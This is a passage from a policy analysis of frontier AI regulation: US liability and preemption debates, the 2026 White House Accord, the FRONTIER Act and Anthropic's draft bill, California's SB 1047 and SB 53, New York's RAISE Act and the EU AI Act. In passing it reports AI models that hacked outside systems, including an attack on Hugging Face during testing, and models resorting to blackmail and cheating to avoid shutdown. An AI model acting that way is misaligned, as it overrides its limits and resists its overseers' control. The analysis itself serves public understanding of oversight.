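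Trump then tried to achieve some of this alone. In December 2025 he issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the state laws remained in force unless a judge struck them down.

In 2026 the debate shifted from whether federal law should override state AI laws to what the states should get in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that combined a national framework with a three-year override of state laws. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

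A single national standard has advantages because developers can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas, and federal officials are better placed than state officials to assess threats to national security. But state laws were the only binding American rules written for frontier models, so replacing them with a weak federal law would reduce protection. In September 2026 a coalition of safety and consumer groups asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. That would sacrifice some of the uniformity companies want, but it would keep a reason for Congress to set the minimum high.

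The wording of a congressional override of state law also matters for lawsuits, because most American personal injury law is state law. A broad override would protect developers from some or all lawsuits, even if Congress did not call it a liability shield.

### The September argument over liability

The shield became a public issue in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own products could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of this within a decade at no more than 10%. Pringle reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, imagined the companies announcing a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to relieve them of liability. He rejected the idea and said that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". He also held OpenAI's management responsible for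 the Hugging Face break-in.

Refusing a liability shield leaves the law unchanged. Victims keep their existing claims, and Bessent did not offer them new ones. They still have to prove fault and find a defendant who can pay.

Hawley described the companies' request differently, saying in a post on 17 September that their chief executives wanted an exemption from antitrust law. He proposed instead to make them liable for what their bots do. An antitrust exemption would let competing developers agree to slow down together without being prosecuted as a cartel, but it would not stop an injured person from suing. Congress could therefore grant the exemption without shielding developers from liability, which might suit those who want both slower development and full liability.

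The day before, David Sacks, the investor Trump chose in 2024 as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had shared an interview with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Lonsdale wanted AI companies to pay for the damage they cause and attacked regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agreed with him about liability but complained that people on the libertarian right were using liability to argue against regulation.

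Marcus pointed to aviation, which has both regulation and liability. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, made the same point about cars, medicines and finance, where companies face government standards, outside checks and incident investigations as well as lawsuits. The investor Mark Cuban pointed out that even liability alone relies on legislators and judges getting AI right, because someone would have to write new liability laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply.

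Hawley had made the same argument to Marcus at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley said that companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and asked why not simply let people sue. Marcus answered that a case can take a decade or more and that laws written before AI have gaps. In a case that long, a frontier AI developer might have replaced the model many times before the verdict.

Hawley's distrust of agencies is easier to defend in 2026 than it was then. Trump recently called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An agency under his control might not use its powers, but a jury can award damages without a president's permission. This is a good reason to keep lawsuits available alongside regulation. However, lawsuits don't help with a catastrophe too large for any developer to pay for, and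 Hawley now supports both lawsuits and regulation.

### Reckless design

Hawley returned to liability at a 30 September hearing about AI agents that had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He compared an agent to any other product and gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Graham (2026) reported the next day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley had introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut.

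Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, because the victim has to show that the developer knew about a serious danger and carried on. A victim who could prove recklessness could usually prove negligence too, so the bill might add little to the civil claims that state law already allows. It would do more in criminal law, because Hawley wanted to make clear that penalties for hacking apply to AI companies. Prosecutors struggle to apply the existing statute to an intrusion that no human intended.

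Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged the senators to go further and adopt strict liability. Most Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country had to keep developing AI, although Ernst acknowledged the fears about it.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft proposal that would help injured people sue developers for damages. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risk the same day. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

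### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary commitments. In August 2026 it reviewed a testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies could voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026).

On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his new term for AI of every kind. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

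- controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and break-ins by the model itself
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes problems

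Banks use a similar arrangement. It improves on the White House pledges of July 2023, under which companies designed their own red-teaming and had no outside auditor. It also applies during training, while the Hawley-Blumenthal ban covers only deployment. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 pledges but did not sign this time.

The accord creates no legal duty, so a company that breaks its promise would not violate any safety rule. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

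In December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have board committees review compliance by then.

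The order of these dates is awkward because the auditors arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies also meet to develop standards and best practices. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works and to press for demanding standards, but it could also find that the company has already decided what counts as enough. The companies also choose the auditors, which creates the usual conflict of interest.

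By then, Bengio had spent three years asking for independent audits. Reports of the signing attribute the accord's language on hacking to that summer's incidents at the companies and do not mention him.

### The FRONTIER Act and its competitors

The main bill in Congress would require outside audits. Its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, took the frontier provisions out of a broader AI package and introduced them separately on 23 July 2026 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). OpenAI had disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, but the sponsors had been working on the text since at least June.

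The bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Its duties increase with the size of the developer. They include publishing model cards (short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), managing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents and submitting to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said it was aimed at only a handful of companies. Basing duties on the company avoids some of the problems of setting a threshold for each model.

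The licences in the FRONTIER Act are for evaluators, which would help keep out auditors who lack the necessary skills or independence. The bill still differs greatly from Bengio's proposal, under which developers themselves need permission.

On 16 October, Politico published a competing draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. It too requires outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This is likely when developers can choose any auditor and gain nothing from a strict one.

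The draft differs most from Bengio's position on the burden of proof. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous. The court would give no special weight to the department's view or to the outside evaluators'. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

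The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The model in the earlier examples, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, could do a thousand times the damage set by the $1 billion threshold. But the developer's lawyers could argue that such an unlikely loss is not imminent. A court might well agree, and by the time the danger was plainly imminent, it could be too late for an order to help. Bengio worries most about this kind of risk, which is unlikely in any given year but enormous if it happens.

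Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI but leave others in place, such as those on child safety. Anthropic's version would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today. For instance, a request like Florida's to halt OpenAI's development might fail if it were based on catastrophic risk.

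Anthropic had a reason to want judges involved. Earlier in 2026 a government order had led it to disable its two most capable models, and in September Trump attacked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for calling for a slowdown. It could reasonably fear that officials with the power to block models would use it against their critics. But Congress could guard against abuse without making officials prove a model dangerous before blocking it. For example, it could let them suspend a release briefly and guarantee the developer a quick hearing to show that the model was safe enough, with the burden of proof on the developer.

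Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It has good security provisions and addresses containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the override was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

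Senate negotiators discussed a plan closer to Bengio's position. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the draft would override state laws. The plan would shift part of the burden of proof to developers, but they would have to show only reasonable steps, and a model can remain dangerous after its developer has taken all of them. Reuters based its account on a Senate aide and a lobbyist, so the details may have changed since.

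Other members proposed narrower measures. One House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, much like the off-switch Bengio asked for in 2023 (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

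The number of bills is a poor guide to their chances, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore support from both parties. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess. He warned against smothering American innovation.

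### Where each tool stood in early December 2026

Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Tool | Status | Federal position |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Dropped | The 2023 framework never became a bill; the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill asks only for later recommendations on licensing |
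| Registration | In force from 2023, then dropped | Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty in January 2025; pending bills would restore some reporting |
| Independent audits | Voluntary, with a compulsory version pending | Six companies are to hire auditors by 31 December; the FRONTIER Act would require audits by licensed evaluators |
| Liability | Pending | Existing law still applies; the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill would add to it |
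| Compulsory insurance | Never taken up | Neither the 2023 framework nor the main 2025 and 2026 proposals include it |

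## California and New York

State legislators got further than Congress in regulating frontier AI. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that would have required frontier developers to hire outside auditors and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California and New York have since enacted frontier AI laws that rely mainly on disclosure.

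### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that no existing system would qualify. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but could not have lowered the $100 million threshold, which would have risen with inflation. As training became more efficient, a model with dangerous abilities could therefore have cost too little for the bill to cover.

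Wiener's aim was to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a serious crime
- other harms of comparable severity

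A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The rule on models acting with little oversight was aimed at loss of control, and it would have applied even if no human intended the harm.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before using or releasing the model, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited any use or release that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm.

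That ban covered internal use, unlike the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, but it exempted training and reasonable evaluation. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the ban might not have applied to them. If the models were large enough to be covered, OpenAI would still have had to secure them and take reasonable care. It would probably also have had to report the incident to the attorney general within 72 hours.

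A court would have judged whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard, by considering how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it and how thoroughly they investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of rivals with similar models. The comparison with rivals could have set a low standard if every company was careless, but the bill made none of these factors conclusive.

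The shutdown duty was weaker than the regulator-controlled off-switch that Bengio wanted. A developer had to be able to stop training a model and to stop every copy under its control. But the developer controlled the switch and decided in advance when to use it.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, and the developer would have published the auditor's report with limited redactions. Developers would have chosen and paid their auditors, but auditors would have had to follow state regulations and would have faced fines for knowingly misrepresenting anything important.

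The attorney general could have sought a penalty from a developer only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. A court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages. A developer that skipped its audit without causing harm would have owed no penalty, though the attorney general could have asked a court to make it comply.

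The bill also dealt with part of the judgment-proof problem. A court could have made a whole group of companies pay if the group had arranged its structure to avoid liability, so a developer could not have protected itself by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Developers also could not have used contracts to pass their liability to customers. But neither rule would have helped if the loss exceeded the group's assets, and the bill did not require insurance.

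SB 1047 would have required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to keep the records for seven years. The bill would not have created a register of models, but the attorney general could have asked for these records, which would have given the state some idea of who was training what.

### What the August amendments removed

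Wiener had weakened the bill on 15 August 2024, after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, who worked at the time for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic had proposed some of the amendments, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

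Wiener's biggest institutional cut was the Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would have supervised developers. The bill instead gave its main tasks to an existing state agency, under a nine-member board whose members could have no financial interest in the companies. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications, and civil penalties for violations that had not caused harm or an imminent threat. The bill no longer named full shutdown or deletion as orders a court could make.

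The amendment's change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" may have mattered more. Developers originally had to give reasonable assurance that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which put some of the burden of proof on them before release. Under the new wording, a court would usually decide afterwards whether they had been careful enough. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every harm. Bengio had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact when he told the Senate that developers should not proceed until they could demonstrate safety.

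Some amendments strengthened the bill. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to officials, and the rules for auditors became binding.

### Bengio's "bare minimum"

A week before these amendments, Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig told Newsom and the legislature's leaders that SB 1047 was the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024). To show how mild the bill was, they pointed out that it did not include licensing, require permission before training or release, or make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. It also relied on companies to assess their own risks.

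In December 2023, Bengio's central request was that developers need permission before training a model and before releasing it. Eight months later, he praised a bill partly because it required neither. The letter gives practical reasons for this. Its signatories would have preferred federal rules, but Congress was deadlocked, and the Supreme Court had recently reduced federal agencies' power to interpret the law. California had led the country on green energy and consumer privacy and was home to many of the leading AI companies. The signatories also valued the bill's protection for whistleblowers, because employees at some frontier companies had described reckless development.

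Bengio gave another reason in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an article published in Fortune on 15 August that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He argued that companies had already promised much of what the bill required, and that turning the promises into law would put competitors on an equal footing. A company that paid for careful testing would then be less likely to lose customers to one that did not.

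In the same article he approved of the bill's reliance on self-assessment, and then wrote that corporations should not be allowed to "grade their own homework". The yearly audit partly reconciles the two statements, since an outsider would have checked whether a developer was following the rules. But the developer would have designed the tests and been the first to judge whether the risk was reasonable. Under Bengio's licensing proposal, officials would have made that judgement. He called the bill a "first step", and the letter shows he knew how far it fell short, so his support for it is weak evidence that he had given up on licences.

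### Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and open models

Bengio's article was a reply to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the deep learning boom. In a Fortune article earlier that month, Li (2024) had objected that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, which no developer could fully predict. She thought its "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later delete. She expected students and academics, who rely on open-weight models, to suffer most. She also criticized the bill for doing nothing about bias or deepfakes.

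Bengio replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control, an exception that Wiener had included to make compliance possible for open-source developers. Under the bill's final text, a developer had no duty to switch off a copy that someone else had downloaded, so Li's main objection on this point was mistaken.

Open-weight developers would still have had a harder time than others. Their tests had to consider what people could do by altering the model, including by removing its safeguards. Someone who spent less than $10 million on altering a model had no duties under the bill, so responsibility for anticipating cheap changes stayed with the original developer. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, thought compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers even after the amendments, according to Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI"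 Catastrophe Coming?*

Bengio did not deny that the law would burden developers of open models. He wrote that for much more advanced open models, compliance would take more than adding "illegal activity" to the list of forbidden uses. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images, in violation of its developer's terms, and that nobody could now withdraw. He wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk was acceptable, since otherwise the most reckless company would decide for everyone. The law is meant to burden developers whose models would become capable of mass killing if their safeguards were removed.

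Andrew Ng argued against regulating AI models at all. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted governments to regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. He added that nobody knew how to build a model that people could not adapt for harm.

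Ng was writing about an earlier version of the bill. His argument is weaker against the final version, under which a developer that took reasonable care would not have been liable. The comparison with a motor also works only for models that act only when instructed, because a model acting with little supervision can do damage that no customer asked for.

### Start-ups, Congress and China

Other opponents included Yann LeCun, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in Li's new company, set up a website urging people to write to legislators. TIME reports that industry groups and investors feared the bill would stifle innovation, harm open-source work and let China take the lead.

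Bengio and colleagues replied that only the largest start-ups could afford to spend $100 million training a model. They thought it absurd to expect big companies to leave the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety tests. They also pointed out that companies that moved their headquarters would not be exempt if they still did business in California, and described the bill as less restrictive than rules in Europe and China.

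Li could partly answer the argument about costs. Academic models were below the threshold in 2024, but universities might cross it if governments invested more in public research, as she wanted. A university with a model of that size would, however, need the same security as a company. Small businesses could also suffer if large developers stopped publishing model weights in response to the law, and the $100 million threshold did not protect them from that.

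Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024). Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again after the bill was amended. They welcomed its whistleblower protection and public reporting, but argued that the tests and standards needed to apply it were badly underdeveloped. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials for making weapons. They also thought that California's rules could not stop someone from publishing a model in another state and Californians from downloading it.

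The lack of good tests is a stronger objection to Bengio's licences than to SB 1047, because SB 1047 asked developers for reasonable care, which requires only the best precautions available at the time. Lofgren and Eshoo were right that a developer with no business in California could ignore the law, but the leading American companies could not. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted California to defer to Congress because AI was a national matter. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so Bengio's judgement about whether California should wait has proved better than theirs.

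### Newsom's veto

On 29 September 2024 Newsom (2024) returned the bill unsigned. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

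Newsom's doubts about regulating models by size have held up well, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. But this was a reason to widen the bill, and the veto left models of every size uncovered. His objection that the bill ignored the settings in which models are used is less convincing. A model that summarises emails for an office may also be able to help someone design a pathogen, so its everyday use is a poor guide to how much harm it could do.

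Newsom rejected some of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, and did not mention open models. Wiener promised that California would continue to lead the debate. The California State Senate press release with his response still named Bengio as a supporter, so the amendments had apparently not changed Bengio's mind.

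### SB 53 and the turn to transparency

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li to propose new guardrails, according to Fortune (2024). The group's final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency, and Wiener turned its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

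SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the bill Newsom had vetoed. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists the main ones. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, update it every year, and send the state its assessments of that risk. Developers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They may not punish employees for taking safety concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate, or use contracts to prevent them from doing so.

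Under SB 53, a developer writes the framework it must follow, so a company that published weak safeguards and kept to them would comply. The law also dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown duty, the mandatory audits and the checks on cloud customers.

The fines are small. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the maximum is $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A model that brings in $100 million a month makes $1 million in about seven hours. Victims can still sue, but SB 53 does little to make their lawsuits easier to win. Wiener told NBC News that SB 1047 had been "more of a liability-focused bill" and that SB 53 focused more on transparency.

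Bengio supported SB 53 in more measured terms than he had its predecessor. In a July 2025 press release from Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, he cited evidence that frontier models would resort to blackmail and cheating to avoid being shut down. He said California could take "a step towards addressing" such risks.

In *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, his 2025 slides for a California Assembly committee, Bengio recommended transparency, compulsory liability insurance, third-party risk evaluations and whistleblower protection. Of these, SB 53 provides only transparency and whistleblower protection. The slides do not mention licensing. Bengio argued that lawsuits could be effective only if developers were open about their safety protocols and risk evaluations. A victim who has to prove carelessness can use any gap between a company's published framework and its conduct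 as evidence. This makes SB 53 more valuable to his programme than its fines suggest, though a cautious lawyer could keep the framework vague.

Bengio's support that year for a separate Californian bill, SB 813, is harder to reconcile with his views on liability. In April, he signed a letter backing the bill, along with Hinton, Russell and others (Fathom, 2025). Under SB 813, the attorney general would accredit private bodies of experts, civil society leaders and industry leaders to write safety standards. Developers who chose to follow the standards would receive "certain legal protections". Depending on how broad these were, a victim might have lost a claim because the developer had met a private body's standards. The signatories admitted that they disagreed about AI policy in general, so the letter may show only that Bengio considered independent standards worth some loss of liability.

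### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Zeff (2025), in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, names Bengio and Hinton among the safety advocates who championed it. The bill was closer than SB 53 to SB 1047 because it banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same amounts for a $100 million model.

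Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An early version had also required a third party to review each developer's safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final act does not.

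Global Relay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the act but would have preferred a single federal standard. The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that, after Hochul's changes, the act went no further in substance than SB 53.

Developers in New York must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. New York's act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce it, write further rules and publish a yearly report. Developers must pay fees to fund the office, so its funding does not depend on their choosing to cooperate. They must also file disclosures with the state, which MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) describes as a registration requirement. New York has come closer to adopting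 registration than any of Bengio's other tools.

| Tool | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | No register; yearly compliance statements to the attorney general | No register; risk assessments sent to the state | Developers file disclosures with a state office |
| Licensing | None, but a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | None | None; a similar ban dropped |
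| Independent audits | Compulsory every year from 2026 | None | None; early plan for outside review dropped |
| Liability | State could sue for damages, plus penalties of up to 10% or 30% of training compute cost | Fines of up to $1 million | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory insurance | None | None | None |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York's developers had no duties under it in early December 2026. Congress could still override both laws. If it does not, the New York office may matter most, because it can add detailed rules without waiting for the legislature. The act does not require developers to carry insurance, but the Department of Financial Services is unusually well suited to study whether Bengio's insurance proposal could work, because it already supervises banks and insurers.

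## The European Union

The European Union has gone further than Congress, California or New York. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report them to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and lets the Commission demand that a developer withdraw a model. The Act does not require a licence or insurance, and it does not compensate victims. The Commission proposed a separate law to make lawsuits over AI easier to win but withdrew it in 2025. Victims must rely on national law and a revised directive on defective products.

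### Models with systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", a danger that arises from the most advanced abilities and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), officials presume a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so it should cover at least some of the 2026 Claude models that fell short of 10²⁶. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent abilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

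This power to designate models makes the Act less vulnerable to improvements in training efficiency than a law with only a fixed threshold. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the current figure as under review.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to *Article 52* (European Commission). The words about learning in advance are important because large clusters are so fast. One that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40% of its peak speed, would reach the threshold in

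10²⁵ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 250,000 seconds ≈ 3 days

If the two-week notification period began only when a model qualified, some models would be finished before officials heard of them. But developers reserve chips long before a large training run, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, so they usually know early that a model will qualify. The duty to notify comes close to the registration Bengio proposed in July 2023. The Commission must publish a list of the models while protecting trade secrets.

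A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the developer can't demonstrate this, the stricter duties still apply to the model. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, as Bengio wanted, but only on whether those duties apply.

Article 55 contains those duties. A developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The first tests must come before release, but the developer's own staff can run them, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). The Act therefore does not require an independent audit.

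Once the developer has done all this, it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission does not approve models in advance, although the Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* might suggest that it does. After release, under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can require safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

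Bengio would require prior permission, so a model with inconclusive test results would stay off the market. Under the Act, such a model can be sold until the Commission finds a reason to intervene. The Act's recall power is closer to what Stuart Russell suggested at the July hearing, though it doesn't work on copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* (European Commission). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million maximum. The Commission must first show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

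### Bengio's part in the Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in a few lines. For example, it requires tests to reflect "the state of the art" but does not list any. In 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice that would add the detail. Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on what the Commission called "technical risk mitigation for systemic risk". Other groups worked on risk assessment and governance. Markus Anderljung, first author of "Frontier AI Regulation", was a vice-chair of the governance group.

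The three groups' work became a single chapter on safety and security in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It is hard to tell which parts Bengio shaped. Outside evaluation belonged more to the groups on assessment and governance than to his, though his name is on the chapter.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it started looking for evaluators early, for instance with a public call, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is understandable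 because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company for offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The developer also still chooses the evaluator, which usually creates a conflict of interest.

Signatories also promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves and explain their judgement in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Bengio wanted officials to make that decision, but the drafters could not have given them that power, because a code can only spell out duties that the Act already contains.

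The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are in some cases stricter than those in American state law. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. California normally allows 15 days for either.

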